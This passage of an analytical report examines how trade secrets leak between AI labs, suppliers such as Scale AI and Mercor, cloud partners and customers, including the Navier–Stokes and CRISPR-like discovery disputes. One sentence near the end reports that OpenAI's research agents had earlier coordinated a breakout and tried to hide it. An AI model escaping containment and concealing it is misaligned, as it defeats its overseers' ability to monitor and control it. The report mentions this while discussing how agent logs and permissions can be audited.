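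Google looked at the old logs three weeks after it asked Ding for his statement. If it had searched them before the video call, Fuller could have asked about the 2022 uploads, and Google could have locked the laptop remotely that day instead of later. But closer monitoring of employees who sell shares or talk to recruiters will mostly affect innocent people, because both are ordinary things to do.

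### Keeping a newcomer's old secrets out

A lab that hires from a competitor also has to keep that competitor's confidential files out of its own work. If a new engineer brings stolen code and a colleague puts it into a product, the lab may face a much stronger lawsuit than xAI's and may have to remove the code from everything built with it.

The simplest protection is for the lab to warn new hires in writing not to bring or use anything confidential from their old jobs, and to ask them to sign a statement that they have kept nothing. Counihan and colleagues recommend such statements. They matter more after the June ruling, which depended partly on what OpenAI's engineers knew. A dated warning gives the lab some evidence that it did not want the secrets, but a manager can undermine it by casually asking a new hire how her last employer solved a problem. Lin did not treat questions about past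 work as encouragement to steal, but a cautious lab would still train its interviewers to ask about a candidate's skills and avoid asking about her employer's methods.

To keep out another company's files, the lab can issue the new hire a new laptop, keep personal drives and cloud accounts off it, and scan uploads for other companies' labels. A scan would probably have missed Ding's copies, because they had lost many of the details that identified them as Google's. If the lab finds a suspect file, its engineers shouldn't open it, because they would then know the secret too. An outside specialist can isolate the file and record what it was. Deleting it quickly might look like destroying evidence.

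The lab can also keep the newcomer off work that overlaps with her old project. Suppose she spent the past year on a competitor's method for training reasoning models. Her new employer might have her spend six months making models run faster, by which time the method may be out of date or public. This is the strongest of the three protections, but the lab will like it least because it probably hired her for what she knows about reasoning models. The June ruling also reduces the legal pressure on labs to keep new hires off such work.

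A departing employee still remembers what she learned. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether an internal Google library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were but that "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". He was half right, since people may use the general skill they have gained, but a specific secret can remain protected even if they carry it only in their heads. The two are hard to tell apart, because an experienced engineer may not be able to say which of her habits came from a confidential document.

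Knowledge of what failed is even harder to control. Suppose the same researcher once saw a promising method waste $20 million of computing time. If her new team proposes it, she only needs to look doubtful, and the team may save the money without her revealing anything. She may not even intend to influence them. No log would record her reaction, and a judge could hardly order her to encourage an experiment she expects to fail.

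A former employer can limit such losses only before employees leave, by telling fewer people. If a tenth of its staff leave each year, 100 of the 1,000 employees who know a secret will leave with it, compared with three if only 30 know it. RAND's experts counted insiders among the main dangers to AI companies, but secrets can be lost this way even if everyone who leaves is honest.

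## Investors and suppliers that serve several labs: Microsoft, Scale AI and Mercor

Even when a lab limits how many of its staff know a secret, it may still have to share it with another company. A cloud provider needs a copy of a model's weights to run the model for customers, and a firm that writes training examples has to know what the lab wants the model to learn. Many of these partners also compete with the lab or work for its competitors.

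### What Microsoft may use from OpenAI

Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. It rents computers to OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, but it also builds its own models. In January 2025, Microsoft said its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property covered models and infrastructure, for use in products such as its assistant Copilot, under a contract that ran through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025).

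The two companies signed a new agreement that October, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms, including how long Microsoft's rights would last.

| Material | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Confidential methods used to develop models and systems | Until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first |
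| Models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI | The same |
| Other models, and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights; the terms give no separate end date |
| Designs for data-centre hardware and software | The same |
| OpenAI's consumer hardware | None |

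Microsoft keeps its rights to weights, architecture and code after its rights to research methods expire, because the terms exclude all three from "research IP", the category that expires first. This exclusion is easy to misread as denying Microsoft access to them.

If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2028, for example, Microsoft would have immediately lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models, but kept its rights to the other models for another four and a half years. With the weights and the fine-tuning code, its engineers could have kept adapting those models and might have worked out some of the techniques behind them. They would also have remembered any methods they had already learned.

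The cut-off gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would have closed its methods to a competitor. The October agreement therefore required the panel to verify any declaration.

The same agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI said these were well above the size of the systems then training the leading models, so they apparently wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods in a competing model of ordinary size. The published terms don't specify which Microsoft employees may see the methods, or whether a firewall separates those employees from the teams that build Microsoft's own models.

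Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can serve all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's list of the new terms doesn't mention confidential methods or the panel, so outsiders can't tell whether the October cut-off still applies. The amendment makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, a competitor, but may put copies of its model weights in more companies' data centres.

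### What the US government found in the companies' files

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to answer questions and hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are cloud providers that also develop their own AI models. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the partners exchanged.

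More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. One cloud company's early list of possible collaborations included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", the kind of secret that RAND's security levels are meant to protect. Another document described a partnership as a bridge until the cloud company's own model was competitive. At least one cloud company could see the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. DeepSeek allegedly used this technique, called distillation, on ChatGPT, but a partner can get permission by contract.

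Employees also carried information between partners. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other, and a company in the study called these embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Embedded engineers also hear which experiments failed, and no log records those conversations.

The cloud companies also learned about their partners' business. One contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance information. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends, and another document compared a partnership to a crystal ball that showed what computing equipment AI would need years ahead. Anthropic has worked with Amazon on the design of Amazon's AI chips, and a chip designer has to learn what calculations its customer's models perform.

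A cloud company can learn some of this without a special partnership. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace where customers can choose among many developers' models, including the cloud company's own. At least one of them tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' and used the figures in business decisions. Microsoft may therefore learn which of a small developer's products are popular if they are sold through its marketplace, even if it has never invested in that developer.

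AI developers also benefited from cheaper computing power and engineers who could fix problems quickly, and at least one sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products. They knew about the risk. In its documents, one company discussed the danger of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research, and a cloud company noted that its partner still felt threatened by it.

The companies had to produce these internal documents, which makes them better evidence than press releases. But the FTC blacked out names and details to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which partnership a finding describes. The phrase "at least one" could mean one company or all three. The documents run only to September 2024. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and did not show that a cloud company had built a competing product from a partner's secrets. The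 report may not lead to any action. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, judged its significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

Contracts allowed most of the transfers in the report. The developers had traded some secrecy for money and computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that Microsoft had received in return all the rights to continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

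### Scale AI's clients leave

OpenAI knew from the start that Microsoft might compete with it. Scale AI's clients, by contrast, had hired a supplier that no lab controlled, and one of their competitors later bought almost half of it.

Scale organises people to write and grade the examples that AI models learn from. To get useful work, a client has to show Scale what its unreleased models produce, where they fail and what it considers a good answer. This can reveal what the client will release next. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

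Sacra's investment analysis *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but pulled back. That was about 13% of Scale's estimated annual revenue at the end of 2024. OpenAI also cut back, but had begun doing so before the Meta deal.

Scale replied that it was still an independent company and would continue to protect its customers' data. Clients had little reason to rely on that promise, because they couldn't continually check who had opened their files and would probably never find out if something leaked to Meta. Even if Scale kept its promise, they would still be paying a company half owned by a competitor. They could switch to other suppliers that offered similar services, including Surge AI and Mercor.

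Later that month *Business Insider* found that Scale had kept training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). The publication reviewed dozens of these files, some of which the clients considered confidential. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

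Open links let a company that brings in many temporary workers start each one at once, without setting up an account. But they leave the company without a reliable record of who has read a file. Strangers could also edit some of the documents. One of them could have changed the instructions for grading answers and made hundreds of contractors teach a client's model the wrong thing, and the client might have noticed only when the model got worse.

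The exposure damaged Scale's promise to keep its clients' secrets apart, because Scale hadn't controlled who could open its documents. Clients had worried that Meta would get special access as a shareholder, but this failure would have put their secrets at risk whoever owned Scale. Meta's own files were among those exposed.

### A rule for rival clients

Banks and consultancies have long employed people who advise competing clients. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash, two British computer-security consultants, published *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, which turned the financial industry's usual precautions into a rule that software could enforce. The title comes from the industry's name for those precautions.

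Under the Brewer–Nash rule, every file belongs to a client, and every client belongs to a group of competitors called a conflict class. The software records which files each worker has opened. Once a worker has opened one client's file, she may not open files from any other client in the same conflict class.

Let *k(f)* be the client that owns file *f*, and *c(f)* that client's conflict class. A worker may open *f* if every file *g* she has already opened belongs either to the same client, *k(g) = k(f)*, or to a client in a different conflict class, *c(g) ≠ c(f)*.

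Most compartments have an access list written in advance. Under the Brewer–Nash model, a new worker may open any client's files, but once she does, she can't open those of that client's rivals. This suits a supplier whose managers don't know months ahead which client will need a particular expert.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor named Maya grades medical answers for a data supplier. The supplier serves two competing labs, Alder and Birch, and a hospital group that competes with neither.

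| Maya's request, in order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Alder's grading guide | Allowed | She has opened nothing yet |
| Open Alder's latest test results | Allowed | Same client |
| Open Birch's grading guide | Refused | Birch competes with Alder |
| Open the hospital group's files | Allowed | Different conflict class |
| Save a note in the hospital group's folder | Refused | The note could contain Alder's secrets |

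Maya still can't see Birch's files after she finishes her work for Alder. The original rule never expires, although a secret about training an AI model may be worthless in a year.

The last refusal is needed even though the hospital has no use for Alder's secrets, because Maya's colleague Tom works for both the hospital and Birch, which the rule also allows. If Maya could paste part of Alder's guide into the hospital's folder, Tom could read it there and take it to Birch without either of them opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore added a second condition, that a worker may write to a client's files only if she has not read confidential files belonging to any other client.

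Taken literally, this condition bars Maya from writing to either client's folder, because she has now read files from both Alder and the hospital. In 1992 the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu criticised the model as too restrictive for practical use, because it did not distinguish a person from the programs that the person runs. A supplier could instead give Maya a separate login for each client and block copying between the logins. The software could then control her files, but the supplier would have to trust her not to retype what she remembered.

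Brewer and Nash made an exception for information disguised so that nobody can tell which client it came from. This is hard when there are few clients. If Alder pays doctors $80 an hour and sees that the average across the supplier's two labs is $100, it can work out that Birch pays $120, assuming both labs pay for the same number of hours.

The rule also makes a supplier less flexible. A supplier with five competing labs as clients needs at least five people to cover the same task for all of them. If only 20 of its contractors know a rare medical specialty, it can offer each lab four of them on average, whereas without the rule every lab could use all 20. A lab may also be unable to use the best specialist because she opened a competitor's file last year, even if she worked on it for only an afternoon.

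### Managers and memories

Suppose one of the supplier's managers oversees both labs' projects. The rule would stop her from opening both sets of files, so the supplier may be tempted to exempt her. Even without an exemption, she would learn a good deal, because to assign staff she has to know that Birch has ordered 10,000 hours of work on cancer diagnosis and wants it by March. She could tell Alder this directly, or she could advise Alder to hire more cancer specialists and present the advice as a hunch.

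Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, and left OpenAI's in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Wang's seat on Scale's board raised the same concern after he moved to Meta. Directors rarely read grading guides, but they may hear about budgets, large orders and launch dates, which can be just as useful to a competitor. Companies sometimes use a clean team, a small group that sees both sides' secrets and passes on only agreed summaries, but they still have to trust its members.

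The rule also can't control what workers remember after they leave. If Maya moves to another supplier, its software will have no record of her work for Alder and will let her open Birch's files on her first day. She may remember that Alder's model improved when graders penalised confident guesses, and grade Birch's answers the same way. The new supplier could ask which labs she has worked for, but her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to say.

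Someone also has to decide which clients compete. Alder and Birch are an easy case, but the hospital group might start training its own medical model, and Maya would then have read two competitors' files without breaking any rule. Microsoft is a harder case because it is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier, customer and competitor. A Brewer–Nash system could separate the Microsoft staff who handle OpenAI's methods from those who build Microsoft's own models, but that separation would defeat the purpose of a contract that lets Microsoft use those methods.

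### The break-in at Mercor

Software that a supplier uses for every client can expose all of them at once, even if no worker opens a file they shouldn't. Mercor learned this in the spring of 2026. The company recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train AI models, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The attack on Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Developers typically download it millions of times a day. The code was designed to collect login details. It was discovered and removed within hours, but Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

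Lapsus$, the group that had earlier stolen source code from Nvidia, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. The timing suggests it used logins collected through LiteLLM, and researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the two groups had recently begun to work together.

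The breach put the personal information of Mercor's contractors at risk, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The labs were worried about their training data and the methods behind it. Unconfirmed reports said the thieves might have taken some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Neither Mercor nor its customers have published a list of what the thieves took.

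Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its proprietary training data had been exposed, and said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated. Meta may have found it easier to stop than the others because it owned nearly half of another supplier.

ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that someone allegedly offered the stolen data for $1 million. The sale would not have been exclusive, so the seller could have found several buyers. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the asking price equaled about 16 hours of their pay. If the files contained even a few large projects, a lab that bought them would have saved far more than $1 million. It would also have seen what other labs were trying to teach their models.

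The Brewer–Nash rule would have done little to prevent this, because a thief who controls the supplier's database doesn't need a worker's account to open files. If the thief steals an account, the rule limits the loss to what that worker may open, but an administrator's account often has access to everything. Separate systems for each client, with their own logins and encryption keys, would help more, unless they all ran the same compromised copy of LiteLLM, whose malicious code could collect the logins for each. This risk is a reason for the separate suppliers in RAND's ISL5.

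Capping outgoing data at ten megabytes per second would have made copying four terabytes take more than four and a half days, but it wouldn't have stopped a document as short as a lab's grading guide from getting out.

Most customers apparently accepted the risk. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Meta had still not returned by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that earlier that month Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

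Scale's clients had reacted more strongly to a competitor's investment than most of Mercor's clients did to a theft. That could be sensible, because a supplier can fix its security after a break-in, but a large shareholder stays. But the labs may also have had less choice by 2026, since some had already left Scale and dropping a supplier makes a lab more dependent on the rest.

### When the supplier sells to the other side

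Some of Mercor's competitors now accuse it of helping the labs' Chinese rivals. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to *Forbes* reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

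In early December 2026 founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a *Forbes* story. The critics would gain if American labs took their business elsewhere, but the 1% figure doesn't refute their criticism. At the $2 billion annual rate that Mercor reached in June, 1% would be $20 million, which could buy a lot of training data. The share of revenue also doesn't show how much Chinese clients learn.

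Mercor could obey the Brewer–Nash rule, with no contractor seeing both an American lab's files and a Chinese lab's, and still give these clients an advantage. Its managers would know from years of orders which kinds of exercises American labs kept buying and which they dropped after a month. They could use that knowledge to design a better product for a new client without copying any documents.

A contract can forbid a supplier to resell a client's data or reuse its grading guides, and a lab can check for obvious copies, but a contract can hardly stop the supplier from getting better at its work. A lab that wants to keep the experience its supplier gains from benefiting competitors has to hire its own experts or pay a supplier enough to work for nobody else. Either way, it gives up the main advantage of a shared supplier, which is not having to find and employ six heart surgeons itself when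 it needs them for only three weeks.

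## Customers' unpublished work and a lab's own research: the Navier–Stokes and CRISPR disputes

A contractor who works for rival labs may carry secrets between them. Scientists who use OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude face a more direct conflict, because the company that holds their unpublished ideas may be working on the same question.

A mathematician gets better help from an AI model by showing it more, including drafts, half-finished arguments and failed attempts. Researchers at the company that runs the model may have a stronger, unreleased one and far more computing power than any university, so even a small hint could let them finish first. This risk mattered little while the models were only assistants. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a discovery of their own, and in both cases a customer wondered whether his drafts had contributed to it.

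The companies' promises depend on the kind of account. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI by default doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' prompts or the answers they get, but it may train on the conversations of people with personal ChatGPT accounts unless they opt out. A university scientist doing professional work on a personal subscription may therefore have weaker protection than a marketing department with an enterprise account. A promise not to train on a conversation also doesn't rule out employees reading it.

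### Two teams and one equation

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as a paddle stirring the water. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. If the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, the solution "blows up" and the equations break down. The official problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force. C and D ask for an example of breakdown, and allow a smooth force. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, a frictionless case that many mathematicians regard as a step towards the full problem.

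Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years using the force term to make such equations blow up, a method called forcing. About a year before the dispute, two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who was employed by Anthropic, took up their approach. They worked with Claude and Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He said the collaboration was personal and neither employer was officially involved. He paid OpenAI from his research funds and had no formal agreement with it.

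The dates below come from Buckmaster's account and from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The times of the two announcements are from Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* and Quanta Magazine.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force |
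| 22 August | They confirm it with Lean, a program that checks proofs |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
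| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean; Buckmaster speaks twice with OpenAI staff |
| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and a statement about the dispute |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

OpenAI's proof establishes versions C and D. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, working at once, found it. OpenAI had given different groups different versions of the problem, along with some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of the easier questions for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result.

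Buckmaster and Alpöge therefore proved a result for the Euler equations with a force, while OpenAI proved results for Euler without a force and Navier–Stokes with one. OpenAI's Euler proof used a method quite different from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Buckmaster bases his suspicion on that similarity. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within days. His argument has some weight, but OpenAI's agents could have reached the same idea from public material. Versions C and D of the problem mention a force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

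The order of events matters more than the similarity of the proofs. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement, then corrected this during the call, saying that a whole team had been involved and that work had begun on the unforced problem. According to OpenAI's published account, separate groups covered all four versions, and the company approached the pair only after finishing its proof on 6 September. Buckmaster, however, says he wrote on 3 September and received a reply that day.

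His email did not name the problem, but it told OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him, and he works on the equations of fluid motion. If the Euler agents started with the others on 1 September, they finished at about the time the email arrived. OpenAI says it switched to Navier–Stokes because of their result. The dated prompts would show when agents first received versions C and D, and whether their instructions changed after the email. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts.

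The two sides also quarrelled over credit. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted Alpöge left off a paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. OpenAI disputes his description of the episode, and no independent account of the calls has emerged, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

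### Four ways for an idea to cross

Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone. An idea could have passed from his work to OpenAI's project in four ways, and a control that blocks one may not block the others.

| Channel | Control that blocks it | Evidence that it was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees read the customer's logs | Access only for named support and safety staff, with a stated reason and a second person's approval | A complete record of who opened the customer's account |
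| AI agents search the logs | No permission or network route from research agents to customer data | The agents' permissions and a record of every tool they used |
| The company trains a model on the customer's work | A no-training contract or opt-out, which software applies before data enters a training set | The account's settings, and a search of the training data for distinctive passages |
| A rumour reveals that a problem can be solved | Telling fewer people; a company rule against starting projects on tips about customers | Plans or prompts that date from before the rumour |

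OpenAI denied that employees or agents had read the drafts, saying they "did not see any of their work through any means" until the pair released it. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. These denials are specific, and the people who made them would look very bad if a court later found them false. But OpenAI published no access records with the statements, so outsiders can't verify them.

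Checking employees' access would be fairly easy. An examiner would need the access history of only the accounts the pair had used, whereas Google had to find Linwei Ding's uploads among six million transfers a day. With the pair's consent, OpenAI could show that history to someone both sides trusted. An employee outside the project might still have read a draft for a legitimate reason and later mentioned it to a colleague. To rule that out, the examiner would also have to ask everyone who had opened the drafts what they had done with them.

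OpenAI said it had isolated and monitored its agents as it does in its other tests of frontier models. It listed the stored internet pages and the ability to run code as examples of the agents' tools. The agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems, and these are stronger evidence of what they did than a list of what they were allowed to do. Another AI system could search the messages for the pair's notation or for attempts to reach customer files. One reason to do this is that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents had earlier coordinated a breakout and tried to hide it.

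Buckmaster said he had asked twice about training on the Codex sessions and had not received an answer the second time. Two days later OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Bubeck's denial to reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," addressed prompting, not training.

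A company de-identifies data by removing names and other details that show whose it is. This protects a patient whose records end up in a training set, but it does much less for a mathematician, because a proof strategy is just as useful without a name attached. It also makes the customer's material harder to find afterwards, since nobody can look it up by account.

The dates make it unlikely that the pair's main result went directly into the new model. They obtained it only 13 days before OpenAI started training, which left little time for it to reach the training data. But their earlier drafts had much longer to get there, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model during the project. Whether OpenAI could have trained on any of this work depends on the type of account and its settings, which neither side specified when describing the dispute.

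An examiner could search the training data for distinctive passages that the pair supplied. A match would show that OpenAI had trained on their text, but not that the text had helped solve the problem. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train one model with the drafts and one without, then compare how often each solved the problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, estimated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). At that price, 20 attempts with each model would cost $600 million, not counting training. OpenAI will never run that experiment, so it makes more sense to settle the question through the rule about what enters the training data.

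Willison complains that companies don't explain what they mean by using data "to improve model performance". An OpenAI employee once told him that the company worked hard to stop models from repeating secrets such as passwords, but would not describe how. Even a perfect filter would not settle Buckmaster's question, because a model could learn from a draft that a certain type of argument tends to work, even if it couldn't reproduce a line of the draft.

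### A rumour was enough

OpenAI says a rumour and the sudden improvement in its new model led it to start the project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved two Millennium Prize problems was also wrong, as they had not solved even one. Buckmaster had heard a version of it from a colleague at his institute, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. He also said that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. The level of detail matters because "someone has solved a big problem" is much less useful than "they are using a smooth force". OpenAI has acknowledged hearing only the more general kind of information.

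Even that can change a company's decision. Suppose an attempt costs $15 million and success is worth $100 million to the company. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 15%. A research director who puts the chance at 5% will spend the money elsewhere, but may change her mind if a rumour raises her estimate to 30%. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unfixed flaw can be enough to make someone set AI agents to look for it.

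Access lists can't stop staff from acting on a rumour about a customer's unpublished work, because the rumour doesn't have to come from the company's customer records. OpenAI could forbid its staff to start projects in response to such rumours. But a company that has promised not to look at its customers' work can't also promise to avoid working on the same problems. On 1 September, OpenAI apparently didn't know whose work the rumour was about, and it could hardly search its customers' conversations to find out.

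Two teams may also reach the same result without any leak. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who did so at almost the same time with help from the same AI. One of the researchers, Ananth, was not surprised, because everyone has access to ChatGPT. Just before posting the work, Ananth remembered having seen the AI's first proposal somewhere. Another group had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI used a newer one that may have tended toward similar approaches. Similarity between two AI-assisted proofs is therefore weaker evidence of copying than similarity between two proofs that people worked out without AI.

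### The repeats in the virus DNA

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic faced much the same question in biology. On 23 September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a leading method of gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

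Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than one. The team had not published its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. The article draws on a *New York Times* story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

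Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on human guidance and earlier knowledge to a greater extent than Anthropic's account of an autonomous discovery implied.

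Anthropic directly addressed two of the four possibilities. It said its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts, and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". The statement about access is in one respect stronger than OpenAI's denial, because it describes what the team can do rather than what it did on one occasion, and an auditor could check it against a list of permissions. Anthropic flatly denied training on transcripts, whereas OpenAI conceded the possibility. That denial is harder to prove than the statement about access, because a transcript can also leave traces in summaries or ratings that a company may not count as transcripts.

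The separation between customers and the biology team matters more because of how Anthropic organised its research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running laboratory experiments. So the people who help decide what Claude learns about biology are on the team that hopes to make discoveries with it. There are good scientific reasons to combine the two jobs, but a firewall between user transcripts and the laboratory won't keep customers' ideas from these researchers unless it also covers the data they train Claude on.

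Anthropic's statement about its team did not mention the agents. The agents left a much smaller record than OpenAI's, with 949 sessions and about 216 million tokens, so someone could search all of it for signs that an agent had opened anything but scientific data, and could also see how the agents noticed the repeats. Anthropic published part of one agent's reaction, in which the agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular". That is consistent with independent discovery, although a model that had learned from someone's notes might write the same sentence.

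There is no report that a rumour prompted Anthropic's search, but researchers outside Copenhagen also knew about these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while its technical report describes a later phase in which they directed the analysis. An initial prompt to look for anything odd in a large database would support Anthropic's account, while one to look beside certain enzymes in certain viruses would support Mestre's guess about human direction.

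Mestre could strengthen his case by publishing dated drafts, which would show what his team knew and when. His conversation history would show what Claude had received. Together, these records could establish that he noticed the pattern first, but not that Anthropic learned it from him. Both teams were examining natural DNA, and two careful searches of it can find the same thing. Coincidence is therefore easier to believe here than in the mathematics dispute, where the suspicious overlap was a choice of method.

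### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's best-documented changes concern how it releases results. On 21 September it announced an independent group to advise on reviewing and communicating AI results in mathematics (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). By then OpenAI's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, which made it much more likely to overtake a customer's project.

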